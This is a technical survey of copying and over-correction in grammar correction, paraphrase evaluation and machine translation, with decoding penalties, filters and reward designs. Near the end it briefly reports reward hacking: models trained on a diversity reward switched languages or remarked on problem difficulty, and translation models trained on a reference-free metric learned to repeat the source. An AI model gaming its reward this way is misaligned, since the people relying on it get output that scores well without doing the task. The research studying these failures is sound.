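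Automatic post-editing, the correction of machine translations, is a similar task. In *Learning to Copy for Automatic Post-Editing*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that human editors keep over 80% of a translation's words. The researchers labelled each word as kept or not by comparing the translation with the human correction, and trained a component to predict these labels. Its predictions reduce the rest of the model's attention to words predicted to need changing. The loss is the sum of three terms, for the corrected sentence, the copy mechanism and the predicted labels.

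For translations from older phrase-based systems, the model reduced TER, here the distance from the human correction, from 24.62 to 18.60. A model with only a copy mechanism reached 19.19. For neural translations, which needed fewer corrections, TER fell only from 15.08 to 14.88, and the model with only a copy mechanism did slightly worse (15.12) than no editing. The predicted labels were right for 85% of words, not far above the accuracy of always predicting "keep".

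### Language models that correct too much

The grammar correctors of 2018 missed most errors. Prompted language models usually over-correct instead, rewriting text that was already correct. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, on essays by learners and native speakers. When the prompt simply asked the models to fix all errors, precision was often below 45%. An instruction to make minimal edits raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of the models, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points.

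Karpo and Chernodub also found, unexpectedly, that models edit less when one request contains many sentences. Going from one sentence per request to 120 raised the share of sentences left untouched from 33.8% to 50.5% for Gemini 3.1-Pro and from 43.8% to 80.7% for the small model Qwen3-8B. As the number of sentences grew, precision rose and recall fell. The three strongest models reached their best F0.5 at 15 sentences per request. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that the model's attention spreads more thinly over a longer input, but they did not test this. With 15 sentences per request and a refined prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.32 on the standard BEA-2019 test.

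That is just below the 78.70 of the fine-tuned model in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025). According to Karpo and Chernodub, this model's training gradually increases the share of examples that need no edits. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues had removed such examples because their model copied too much.

Instructions to limit edits can also make a model miss errors. In *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (2026), detailed minimal-edit rules caused Gemini 3.1-Pro to skip three types of error entirely, although GPT-4.1-mini with a basic prompt had corrected some of them.

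Other methods filter the edits afterwards. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes a system that makes a language model over-correct and then uses a smaller model to remove the bad edits. The over-correction raised recall for every error type in the comparison. For models that label each word with an edit, *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) mentions a simpler control, which is to add a bonus to the KEEP label at decoding.

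In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) sampled eight corrections of each sentence and kept only the edits that appeared in at least a set number of them. A missing article has few possible corrections, so the same edit recurs, while stylistic rewrites vary from sample to sample. The same effect made "substantial" more probable than any one of its synonyms, but here it removes unwanted edits.

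On web text with few errors, voting raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8 to 37.9 and lowered its recall from 61.5 to 33.1. For every 100 real errors, the model made about 195 fewer wrong edits and 28 fewer correct ones. Goto and colleagues chose the minimum number of votes separately for each dataset and model. On the web text, requiring all eight votes worked best for all three models they tested. On JFLEG, whose references also make sentences more fluent, the best minimum was one to three votes, and voting lowered F0.5 for two of the three models.

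## Paraphrase datasets on which repeating the input scores well

On two widely used paraphrase datasets, repeating the input sentence unchanged scored about as well as the best published models, or far better. An unchanged sentence is always a failure in paraphrasing, where the task is to keep the meaning and change the wording, though it is often the right answer in grammar correction.

### The parroting baseline

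Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, submitted every input sentence as its own paraphrase on three datasets. Quora contains pairs of equivalent questions from the question-and-answer site, and Twitter contains pairs of tweets that link to the same web page. MSCOCO contains photo captions, and researchers treat captions of the same photo as paraphrases. The table compares the unchanged input's scores with the best published score for each metric. Higher is better for BLEU and METEOR, and lower is better for TER.

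| Dataset | BLEU, input / best model | METEOR, input / best model | TER, input / best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 65.26 / 45.74 | 41.73 / 20.18 | 41.87 / – |
| Quora | 41.59 / 43.54 | 38.60 / 33.6 | 45.22 / 39.5 |
| MSCOCO | 19.0 / 44.0 | 23.9 / 34.7 | 70.4 / 37.1 |

People who share an article often repeat its headline, which probably explains the high overlap on Twitter. But the METEOR gap there may be exaggerated. On Quora, the unchanged input had a lower BLEU than the best Twitter model but almost twice its METEOR, so the two groups may have computed METEOR differently.

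MSCOCO is different because five people described each photo independently and often mentioned different things. Turning one caption into another therefore takes many more edits (a TER of 70.4), but the captions also differ in meaning. In an earlier study, human raters gave pairs of captions 3.38 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.82 for Quora's question pairs. Copying therefore fails on the dataset whose "paraphrases" are the least equivalent, and Mao and Lee question whether MSCOCO is suitable for the task at all.

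They also cut words from the start of each input. On Twitter, the remaining words still scored higher than the best published BLEU with 42% of the input removed, and higher than the best METEOR with 56% removed. On Quora, removing slightly more than 10% left METEOR only 3.8% below the best model. A sentence with its beginning missing is not a paraphrase or even a usable sentence, so these scores are weak evidence of quality.

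One weakness of the comparison is that the earlier papers did not publish their test splits. Mao and Lee therefore scored copying on the whole of Quora and Twitter, then drew hundreds of random test sets as a check. Across 1,200 Quora samples, copying's BLEU never exceeded 43.12, just below the best model's score, and its METEOR never fell below 37.85, well above the best model's. The Twitter samples averaged a BLEU of 74.97, almost ten points above the full dataset. Simple random samples should average about the same as the full dataset, so the choice of sentences evidently matters, although copying outscores the models on either figure. The other weakness is that 64% of Quora's sentences have only one reference, and a good paraphrase can easily share few words with it.

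Mao and Lee suggest that the published models may have been parroting their input, or that BLEU and METEOR may be unsuitable for evaluating paraphrases. Their results support the second explanation much better than the first. A model that returned every input unchanged would have matched the parroting score, but the best Twitter model scored about 20 BLEU points lower. If the test sets were comparable, that model must have changed its inputs considerably. The earlier papers printed only a few example outputs, so it is hard to judge whether it changed the wording well.

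In *SMCLM*, Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata (2025) repeated the test on splits they published and ran the competing systems themselves. On Quora, the unchanged input scored 36.5 BLEU (counting matches of up to three words), compared with 12.2 for a fine-tuned T5 and 8.2 for GPT-4o-mini. On MSCOCO, it roughly tied with the best systems. Their procedure somewhat favours the unchanged input, because they picked the best of each system's five candidates using a score that penalizes overlap with the source, which tends to reduce overlap with the reference too.

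### Subtracting the overlap

A simple remedy is to subtract points for resembling the source. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, reference) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, source)

An exact copy has a BLEU of 100 with its source, so at α = 0.8, repeating the input on Quora scores 0.8 × 41.59 − 0.2 × 100 = 13.3. The best published model scores higher however much it copies, because its minimum is 0.8 × 43.54 − 0.2 × 100 = 14.8.

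On Twitter, the same weight penalizes copying too little. The parrot scores 32.2, and the best model scores 36.6 before the penalty for overlap with the source, so it wins only if its BLEU with the source is below 22. At α = 0.7, it would win with a BLEU below 54. The problem is worse on the splits of Perełkiewicz and colleagues, where the Quora parrot scores 9.2 at α = 0.8 and GPT-4o-mini could not exceed 6.6 even if it shared no words with the source. At α = 0.7, GPT-4o-mini is narrowly ahead, so whether a good paraphraser outranks a parrot can depend on a weight that researchers set by hand.

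Sun and Zhou used iBLEU to tune a paraphraser made of two statistical translation systems, one from English to Chinese and one back. Two annotators each judged 100 outputs from every version of the paraphraser, giving 200 judgements per version.

| Tuning | BLEU with references | BLEU with source | Judged "same meaning" | Judged "different sentential form" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each system tuned separately | 27.16 | 35.42 | 88 | 58 |
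| Together, α = 1 (BLEU only) | 30.75 | 53.51 | 114 | 11 |
| Together, α = 0.9 | 28.28 | 48.08 | 92 | 20 |
| Together, α = 0.8 | 27.39 | 35.64 | 91 | 57 |
| Together, α = 0.7 | 23.27 | 26.30 | 60 | 83 |

Tuning on BLEU alone made the system copy much more. With the penalty at α = 0.8, copying fell back to about its level before tuning. At α = 0.7 the wording became more varied than before, but the number of outputs judged unusable rose from 19 to 35. Below 0.6, the sentences became incomprehensible. This is probably because iBLEU measures meaning only indirectly, through overlap with the references, so once the penalty is heavy enough, a string of irrelevant words scores better than a careful paraphrase that reuses some of the source.

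### A translation model that parrots

Mao and Lee could not show that any published model parroted its input, but a well-documented model by Thompson and Post (2020) does. In *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, they trained a single network to translate between 39 languages and then used it to translate English into English. They measured the average log-probability per token that it gave to three outputs, and did the same for a model trained on 50 million machine-generated English paraphrases. Each test sentence had two independent human translations, so the second could serve as a human paraphrase of the first.

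| Output | Multilingual translator | Trained paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own beam search output | −0.225 | −0.501 |
| Exact copy of the input | −0.303 | −1.157 |
| Human paraphrase | −2.187 | −2.246 |
| BLEU of beam search output with the input | 82.8 | 31.9 |

The translator's score of −0.303 for the copy corresponds to a typical probability of 0.74 per token, and its score of −2.187 for the paraphrase corresponds to 0.11. Over 20 tokens, the copy would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ times as probable as the paraphrase. The model is unlikely to have learned copying from its training data, because Thompson and Post had removed sentence pairs with excessive overlap. It learned to express the meaning of its input as exactly as possible in the requested language, and when that is the input's own language, the most exact expression is usually the input itself. Valid paraphrases also have to share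 probability with one another, as the replacements for "substantial" did.

This preference suits the model, which was designed to score translations. It takes the human reference as input, and the score is the probability it gives to the translation being tested, averaged with the probability in the reverse direction. A translation identical to the reference should get the top score, and any difference should lower the score, ideally by more if it changes the meaning.

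Their example uses the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid". An exact copy gets −0.13, the paraphrase "Jason attended the University of Madrid" gets −0.57, and a version that puts the university in Berlin gets −1.06. BLEU reverses the order of the last two, giving the paraphrase 41.1 and the version with the wrong city 78.3. On a standard test of how well metrics agree with human judgements of single sentences, the model matched or beat every earlier metric in all languages except Gujarati, which was not in its training data.

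The preference for copies contributed less to this success than one might expect. The trained paraphraser was usually not significantly worse when used as a metric in the same way. It barely distinguishes close matches from exact ones, but only about 8.5% of the translations were close enough to the reference for this to matter.

### Penalizing overlap during decoding

In a follow-up paper, *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020), Thompson and Post turned the same network into a paraphraser without retraining it. Before each decoding step, their program finds the words that would complete a run of n words from the source, for n from 1 to 4. It then subtracts

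α × n⁴

from the log-probability of each such word. The penalties add up, because a word that completes a run of four also completes runs of three, two and one. At α = 0.003, repeating an isolated source word costs 0.003, which is next to nothing, but the fourth word of a copied run costs 0.003 × (1 + 16 + 81 + 256) = 1.06, which divides its probability by 2.9.

Suppose the decoder has copied "the expedition encountered" and gives "substantial" a probability of 0.40 and "big" 0.10. The penalty lowers "substantial" to 0.14, so greedy decoding still copies it. At α = 0.006, it falls to 0.05, and the decoder chooses "big" instead. This ends the copied run, so the next source word is barely penalized. The decoder can therefore keep names and dates, as long as it changes something around them. When Thompson and Post penalized all run lengths equally, the decoder avoided nearly every source word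 and the output was no longer fluent.

They then chose α = 0.003 so that the output overlapped with its source as much as the trained paraphraser's did. Human raters gave the penalized translator 87.5 out of 100 for preserving meaning and the trained paraphraser 81.0. Their outputs were almost equally grammatical (95.0% and 94.5% of sentences, respectively). A higher α lowered both scores.

Thompson and Post suspect that the trained paraphraser learned errors from its data, which came from machine translation of Czech sentences into English. They give the example of Turkish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she". A translator can correctly turn the same Turkish sentence into "She went to the store" or "He went to the store", but a paraphraser trained on that pair learns to change people's gender. A decoding penalty does not require training on paraphrase pairs.

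### Withholding the source words

Perełkiewicz and colleagues made copying harder by withholding the source words from the model. In their system, SMCLM, a separate encoder compresses the sentence into one vector of 768 numbers, and a small GPT-2 learns to write the sentence from that vector alone. Since sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, they hoped GPT-2 would produce one of several possible wordings.

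SMCLM writes five candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the best score on

3 / (2/S + 1/(1 − O))

where S is the similarity in meaning between source and candidate, according to another sentence encoder, and O is their BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact copy makes 1 − O zero, and its score is 0. A near-copy with S = 0.98 and O = 0.88 scores only 0.29, whereas a paraphrase with S = 0.85 and O = 0.30 scores 0.79. The exact-match penalty of Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues, by contrast, vanishes after a single change. The score is too generous to loose paraphrases, however. A candidate with no words in common and a similarity of just 0.5 gets 0.60, twice as much as the near-copy.

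The next table gives the average overlap with the source (BLEU) and similarity in meaning for all candidates, on a scale of 100. The news sentences are longer than the Quora questions. The SMCLM row is for the version trained on ten million general English sentences.

| System | Overlap, Quora | Meaning, Quora | Overlap, news | Meaning, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language and back | 88.3 | 93.5 | 81.0 | 89.4 |
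| T5, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 43.2 | 84.0 | 63.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 7.6 | 75.5 | 3.2 | 75.1 |
| SMCLM | 54.9 | 83.5 | 18.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 32.1 | 83.4 | 45.2 | 83.2 |

On Quora, SMCLM keeps the meaning about as well as T5 and GPT-4o-mini, but its output overlaps more with the source. On news, it copies far less and loses much more of the meaning. One vector probably can't hold all the details of a long sentence, a bottleneck the earliest encoder-decoders also had. Perełkiewicz and colleagues also saw the model alter names and numbers, and suggest adding a copy mechanism to prevent this.

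The fine-tuned GPT-2's very low overlap may result from a decoding rule that barred the models from repeating any pair of tokens. GPT-2 reads the source and writes the paraphrase as one continuous text, so in standard software the rule would also forbid every pair of tokens in the source. T5 has a separate encoder, so the rule would affect only repetition within its output. If this explanation is right, the ban may also explain why GPT-2's similarity is 8 to 13 points below T5's, though the two models also differ in size and design.

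### Rewards for meaning and difference

Reinforcement learning can build the same trade-off into the model, but a reward for similarity in meaning, like the relevance score in DRESS, is highest for a copy. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite sentences to make them harder to translate. An early version of its reward kept rising as similarity approached 1. The final version gives +0.5 for any similarity of at least 0.70 and −0.5 below that, so a near-copy gets no more than a freer rewording that meets the threshold. Leaving out the reward for meaning is risky too. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rephrase web pages, measured similarity to the source with BERTScore, which compares word vectors. The average was 0.75 with a meaning reward and 0.56 without it.

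Models can also exploit a reward for different wording. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded distinct four-word runs in answers to mathematics problems. The model often earned the reward by switching to another language or by commenting on how hard the problem was. A paraphraser trained to avoid the source's words could also switch languages, since a translation shares almost no words with its source.

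Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, use a meaning check that a model can't trade against variety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to reword factual questions so that a second model, which answers the original question correctly, gets the reworded one wrong. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each paraphrase has kept the meaning. If it has not, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward in the first stage of training is

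R = 1 + D

where D ranks the samples for one question by how much they differ from one another. In the second stage, a wrong answer from the other model adds 1 or 2 points, and a correct answer makes the whole reward 0.

D does not compare a paraphrase with the source, so a single copy among varied samples could rank highly. The second stage corrects for this by giving an exact copy no credit. The other model has already answered the source question correctly, and because it answers without random sampling, it will answer the copy correctly too.

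| Model | Meaning kept | Diversity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.68% | 0.90 |
| After the first stage | 80.37% | 0.86 |
| After both stages | 87.46% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 98.28% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 96.41% | 0.88 |

Training improved the small model on both measures. Qwen3-4B has the highest score for meaning because it often returns near-copies, the same fault that BLEU scores don't reveal on Quora. DeepSeek-V3 did well without special training, but it also scored meaning for every model, including itself. Diversity here again means difference between samples, so the table does not show how much any model's outputs differ from the source.

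Yu and colleagues also judged their paraphrases by their usefulness for another task, as Mao and Lee had suggested. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the paraphrases and tested it on questions that DeepSeek-V3 had reworded in up to eight ways. The share of questions that it answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.72% to 18.33% on the dataset they had trained on, and from 6.09% to 10.62% on another. The share answered correctly in at least one wording fell, from 42.03% to 35.96% on the first dataset. Yu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on near-copies, so some of the gain may come from extra practice with factual questions rather than from varied wording.

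## Machine translation systems that return the source sentence

A correct translation usually repeats little of its source beyond names and a few other words, but translation systems sometimes return a whole sentence untranslated. Faulty training pairs are one cause, but copies are more common in the systems' output than in their training data, so decoding must also contribute.

### Copies in the training data and in the output

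Ott and colleagues noticed the problem while plotting the outputs of an English–French model. They sampled many translations of four test sentences and compared each sample's probability with its BLEU score. For one sentence, about the first nine episodes of a series, a tight cluster of samples had very high probability but very low BLEU. These samples repeated the English source almost word for word.

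Near-copies made up 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs but a larger share of the English–French model's output. That share grew with beam width, from 2.6% at a width of 1 (greedy decoding) to 2.9% at 5, 3.2% at 10 and 3.5% at 20.

To test whether the training pairs were responsible, Ott and colleagues took 270,000 English–German pairs from news commentary, which contained no copies, and replaced a random share of the German sentences with their English sources. Replacing just 1% lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU points at a beam width of 20. Replacing 10% cut it by more than half at every beam width except 1 (greedy decoding).

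These results help explain the older puzzle of why translations get worse beyond a certain beam width, even though a wider beam finds more probable translations. On 500 English–French test sentences, BLEU fell from 41.6 at a width of 5 to 33.5 at a width of 200. But on the clean news commentary, BLEU improved as the beam got wider.

The models had learned roughly the right amount of copying. When Ott and colleagues sampled from them at random, exact copies were too rare at low noise levels and too common at high ones, but exact and partial copies together matched the share in the training data. Beam search returned copies far more often than sampling did. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, by Müller and Sennrich, reports that when copies made up about 10% of the training pairs, they made up around 50% of the beam search outputs.

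### Why a wider beam finds the copy

Ott and colleagues also measured the probability of each word in a copy. The first copied word has a very low probability, about equal to the rate of copies in the training data, but after about three words the rest of the copy is almost certain. In the training data, a French "translation" that begins with three English words nearly always continues in English.

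Suppose a sentence has 25 words, and the model gives each word of its best translation a probability of 0.8. At every position, one alternative has a probability of 0.1 and many others have very low probabilities. The first three words of the copy have probabilities of 0.02, 0.6 and 0.8, and every later word has 0.99. The table shows how the copy ranks among all partial outputs of the same length.

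| Words written | Probability of best translation | Probability of copy | Rank of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 3rd |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.0095 | 6th |
| 11 | 0.086 | 0.0089 | 13th |
| 12 | 0.069 | 0.0088 | 2nd |
| 25 | 0.0038 | 0.0077 | 1st |

The translation's probability falls by a fifth with every word, while the copy's barely falls after the third. Beam search with a beam of 5 drops the copy after the fourth word and returns the translation. With a beam of 20, it keeps the copy to the end, when the copy is twice as probable as the translation.

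This mechanism doesn't explain why greedy decoding returned near-copies for 2.6% of sentences, since a first word with a probability of 0.02 would never be the most probable. A likely reason is that copies are concentrated in certain kinds of text. Web pages often leave menus and copyright notices untranslated, and for such a sentence the model may correctly predict that the "translation" is a copy. Some near-copies may also be legitimate, such as lists of names.

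### When the copy is the most probable sentence

The copy can come first even if the model has learned the data perfectly. In *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) considers training data in which 1% of the targets are copies. If a sentence has more than 100 equally likely translations, they share the remaining 99%, so each has a probability below 0.0099, while the copy has 0.01. More generally, with a share ε of copies and N equally likely translations, the copy ranks first when

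ε > (1 − ε) / N

A sentence can have over 100 translations. Seven independent choices between two equally good options, such as two synonyms or two word orders, give 2⁷ = 128. Each further choice halves the probability of every translation but leaves the copy's probability unchanged. With 20 such choices, one copy in a million training pairs is enough to make the copy more probable than any single translation. Long sentences involve more choices, so they are more at risk of being copied.

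Some translations of a sentence are more likely than others, and a copy is the most probable output only if it is more likely than the most common translation. The sentence "(The President cut off the speaker)" occurs almost 800 times in the English–French training data of Ott and colleagues, with 36 different translations. The most common of these must account for at least 2.8% of those occurrences, which is more than the overall share of copies. For a short set phrase like this one, a perfect model would therefore still assign a higher probability to a translation than to the copy.

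Trained models are probably more vulnerable to copying than a perfect model would be, because they spread probability over too many translations. Ott and colleagues compared French translations of the same English sentence. Two human translations had an average BLEU of 44.5 against each other, while two random samples from the model had 28.6. If each good translation gets less probability than it should, it is easier for a copy to be more probable.

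Dividing the log-probability by the number of words is a common correction for outputs that are too short, but it does not help against copying. As Yoshida and colleagues point out, a copy is about as long as a good translation, so the correction affects both alike.

The argument does not imply that the most probable output is always a copy, since other faulty outputs compete with it. Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable output, on a Chinese–English model. For 57.7% of the sentences, that output was empty, and they saw no other type of fault. When they fixed the output length, trying lengths of up to 12 tokens, the most probable translation was nearly always fluent and relevant, provided the length was sufficient. Good translations can rank just below the faulty output, which suggests that excluding the fault may be enough to recover them.

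### Neural and statistical systems

Older statistical systems are much less sensitive than neural ones to copies in their training data. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, trained one system of each kind to translate from German to English. They then added pairs that had the same German sentence on both sides, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data. A separate experiment used pairs with the same English sentence on both sides. The table gives BLEU scores.

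| Copies added, relative to clean data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, German copies | 27.2 | 17.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Statistical, German copies | 24.0 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| Neural, English copies | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.9 |

With 20% added, 60% of the neural system's outputs were identical to the German source. The statistical system never produced more than one exact copy. With 10% added, 57% of the neural outputs were closer to the source than to the reference, so many of them were partial copies.

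The difference probably comes from how the two systems build a sentence. A statistical system looks up short phrases in a table of counts, where a few copied pairs add a rare extra entry for each phrase. Using one copied entry does not make the next one more probable. A neural decoder predicts each word from all the words before it, so a few copied words are enough to make it copy the rest.

Khayrallah and Koehn made the copies from the same texts as the clean pairs, so the training data contained both translations and copies of the same kind of sentence. This may be a harsher test than real web data, in which copies are probably concentrated in menus and notices. But real data did similar damage to the neural system. Adding an equal amount of unfiltered text from Paracrawl, a collection of translations from the web, lowered its BLEU from 27.2 to 17.3, while the statistical system gained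 1.2 points.

In a sample of 200 Paracrawl pairs, 4% were identical on both sides, another 10% had German on both sides, and 41% contained sentences that were not translations of each other. Adding as many mismatched pairs as clean ones lowered the neural system's score by only 1.9 points, while adding German copies equal to 5% of the clean data lowered it by 9.6. The untranslated pairs could therefore account for most of the damage Paracrawl caused, although the sample contained only eight identical pairs.

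### Copying inherited from pretraining

A translation model can also learn to copy before it sees any translations. Many systems start from a model pretrained on ordinary text to restore sentences in which some words are missing or altered. In this task, about 65% of the output words are copied from the input, compared with under 10% in translation.

Liu and colleagues compared two English–German models trained on the same 4.5 million sentence pairs, one starting from random parameters and the other from mBART, a pretrained multilingual encoder-decoder. After 100 training steps, 89% of the words in the pretrained model's output were copied from the source, while the randomly initialized model had copied nothing. The pretrained model then gradually copied less, and the randomly initialized model learned to copy names. Their copying rates ended up close, but the pretrained model still copied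 more.

The table compares the two models by their copying ratio (the copy rate for single words) and their copying error rate (the share of copied words missing from the reference). The last column shows the effect of a penalty on copying.

| | Reference | Random start | Pretrained | Pretrained, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying ratio | 8.5% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Copying error rate | – | 17.4% | 27.6% | 16.8% |
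| Sentences with over 50% overlap | 9 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Copying ratio where the reference copies nothing | 0% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| BLEU | – | 28.3 | 29.4 | 29.6 |

Pretraining improved the translations overall, despite the extra copying. Most of the additional errors involved proper nouns, for which the copying error rate rose from 14.5% to 27.3%. In one example, the pretrained model translated "Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi" as "Feldherr Marshal Hussein Tantawi", leaving "Marshal" in English. A separate German language model also scored the output as less fluent.

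The penalty is applied during decoding and needs no retraining. At each step, the program multiplies the probability of every word that occurs in the source by a constant α, except for punctuation and the end marker. Liu and colleagues chose α = 0.7 on separate data. Suppose the model gives "Marshal" a probability of 0.45 and the correct German continuation 0.35. The penalty lowers "Marshal" to 0.32, so greedy decoding chooses the German word. A name with a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.63, which is still much higher than any alternative.

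The penalty reduced wrong copying much more than correct copying. The ratios in the table imply that, per 1,000 words of output, the pretrained model copied about 78 words correctly and 30 wrongly without the penalty, and about 77 correctly and 15 wrongly with it. BLEU rose from 26.2 to 26.7 on the 1,229 test sentences whose references contain no words copied from the source, and by only 0.1 on the other 1,774.

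The penalty probably helps more in practice than the results on the full test set suggest. About half of the test sentences were originally German, and their English "source" was a human translation. On the sentences originally written in English, which are closer to what users would submit, the penalty reduced the pretrained model's copying error rate from 34.4% to 20.3%.

Some texts need more copying. Liu and colleagues also trained a German–English model on medical texts and tested it on texts about information technology. Setting α to 1.2, which makes copying more likely, raised BLEU from 29.8 to 31.5. The best value therefore depends on the kind of text, and a value tuned on news could worsen the translation of a software manual.

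### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to remove copies from the training data. Ott and colleagues trained a model on clean news commentary, used it to score the sentence pairs in a larger collection, and discarded those with low scores. This cut the collection from 5.9 million pairs to about 4 million. They also tried rejecting any finished beam search output that shared at least 50% of its words with the source. Each method greatly reduced the harm from wide beams, and combining them gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU points above the original system.

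That gain is small compared with the losses in the artificial-noise experiments. Real training data contains fewer copies, and most systems use a beam narrow enough to miss many copied outputs. The filter also removed other bad pairs, so part of the gain may be unrelated to copying.

Filtering cannot remove copying that comes from pretraining, and deciding what to filter is not simple. Exact copies are easy to find, but Khayrallah and Koehn note that some are useful, such as lists of country names spelled the same in both languages. Near-copies are harder to judge.

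Rejecting outputs works whatever causes the copying, but only if the beam also contains a good translation. It misses single copied words such as "Marshal", and it would reject the nine correct references in Liu and colleagues' test set that share more than half of their words with the source. The penalty applies at every step, so it handles single words and also makes whole copies less likely. A factor of 0.7 per copied word makes a 20-word copy about 1,250 times less likely.

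Another option is Eikema and Aziz's rule, which picks the random sample most similar to the others. It can favour copies in simplification, but in translation a copy has little in common with the good outputs. Suppose 10 of 100 samples are copies, and the average similarity is 1 between two copies, 0.5 between two translations, and 0.1 between a copy and a translation. A copy then averages 0.19 and a translation 0.46. With these similarities, the rule would pick a copy only if copies made up more than about 31% of the samples.

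Müller and Sennrich tested this rule with 100 samples per sentence. With about 10% of copies in the training data, it reduced the share of copies in the output from around 50% to below 10%. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, it beat beam search by a wide margin, with a gain of more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic–German. With few copies, the two methods performed comparably, and on clean data the rule did not generally beat beam search. The rule requires far more computation than beam search. Müller and Sennrich call the test artificial, since copies are easy to filter out.

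### Copied text that helps training

Some researchers deliberately add copies to the training data when they have plenty of text in the target language but no translations of it. Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, started with models trained on about 4 million English–French or English–German pairs from sources other than the European Parliament. They then added French or German text from the Parliament and tried several ways of supplying the missing English side. The table gives BLEU scores on parliamentary text.

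| Source side of the added text | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| No text added | 31.25 | 21.36 |
| Meaningless placeholders | 30.89 | 21.73 |
| Copy of the target | 31.65 | 22.15 |
| Copy with every word marked | 32.01 | 22.58 |
| Marked copy with words deleted and reordered | 31.87 | 22.92 |
| Machine translation into English | 33.30 | 23.00 |
| Real English sentence | 35.10 | 26.74 |

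Marking attaches a language label to each copied word so that the model cannot confuse the French word "resume" with the English one. Plain copies added 0.4 points for French and 0.8 for German. For German, marked copies with deletions and reordering came within 0.1 points of machine translation, which takes far more computation. These gains were limited to parliamentary text. On news, the copies made little difference for German and slightly lowered the score for French in most versions.

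The model learned to copy French input but still translated English. Burlot and Yvon found that its loss averaged 0.33 for repeating French sentences, compared with 58.52 for translating real English sentences.

The results don't contradict those of Khayrallah and Koehn, because the copies here are in the target language, French. Training on French–French pairs teaches the model to repeat French input, which its users don't enter, whereas English–English pairs would teach it to repeat the English they do enter. In Khayrallah and Koehn's own experiment, German copies ruined a German–English system, while the same amount of copied English lowered the score by at most half a point. They also cite a 2017 study by Currey and colleagues in which copied target-language text improved translation between English and Romanian and between English and Turkish, and did no harm for English and German.

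### Language models that leave text untranslated

General-purpose language models also tend to repeat their input. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model without instruction training. The response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, and many of the rest simply repeated the prompt. Users rarely see such outputs because these models usually sample their answers.

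Recent studies mostly count untranslated sentences as one kind of output in the wrong language. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that language models' detached translations are mostly in the wrong language, contain extra text, or are failed attempts to translate. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) defines a "clean translation rate", the share of outputs that contain neither explanations nor text in the wrong language. Untranslated sentences and translations into a third language both lower this rate. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) has a separate category for untranslated content and counts an error only if the text needed translating, so a copied name is not an error.

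Common scores can miss these failures. COMET, a neural network that rates translations mainly by meaning, does not penalize output in the wrong language. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) notes that COMET can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. The same study found that heavy spelling errors in the prompt made every model tested more likely to answer in the wrong language.

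A flaw in a score becomes more serious when the score is used as a training reward. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation for languages with few or no example translations, so they needed a reward that works without references. They used MetricX, which compares the output directly with the source on a scale from −25 to 0. Training on this type of score alone led models to repeat the source in some language directions, because an exact copy keeps the meaning and gets a perfect score. The relevance score in DRESS had the same weakness, but it was only a small part of the reward.

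Their method, WALAR, adds two checks. The first matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the output, and lowers the reward if words are missing or superfluous. The second identifies the language of the output. The reward is

r = −25 if the language is wrong, and MetricX + 20 × (word match) otherwise

where the word match is an F1 score between 0 and 1. Suppose a good translation gets −3 from MetricX and a word match of 0.8, for a total of 13. Without the language check, an exact copy would get 0 from MetricX and a word match close to 1, for a total of almost 20. The first check alone would therefore make copying even more attractive, and the language check has to prevent it.

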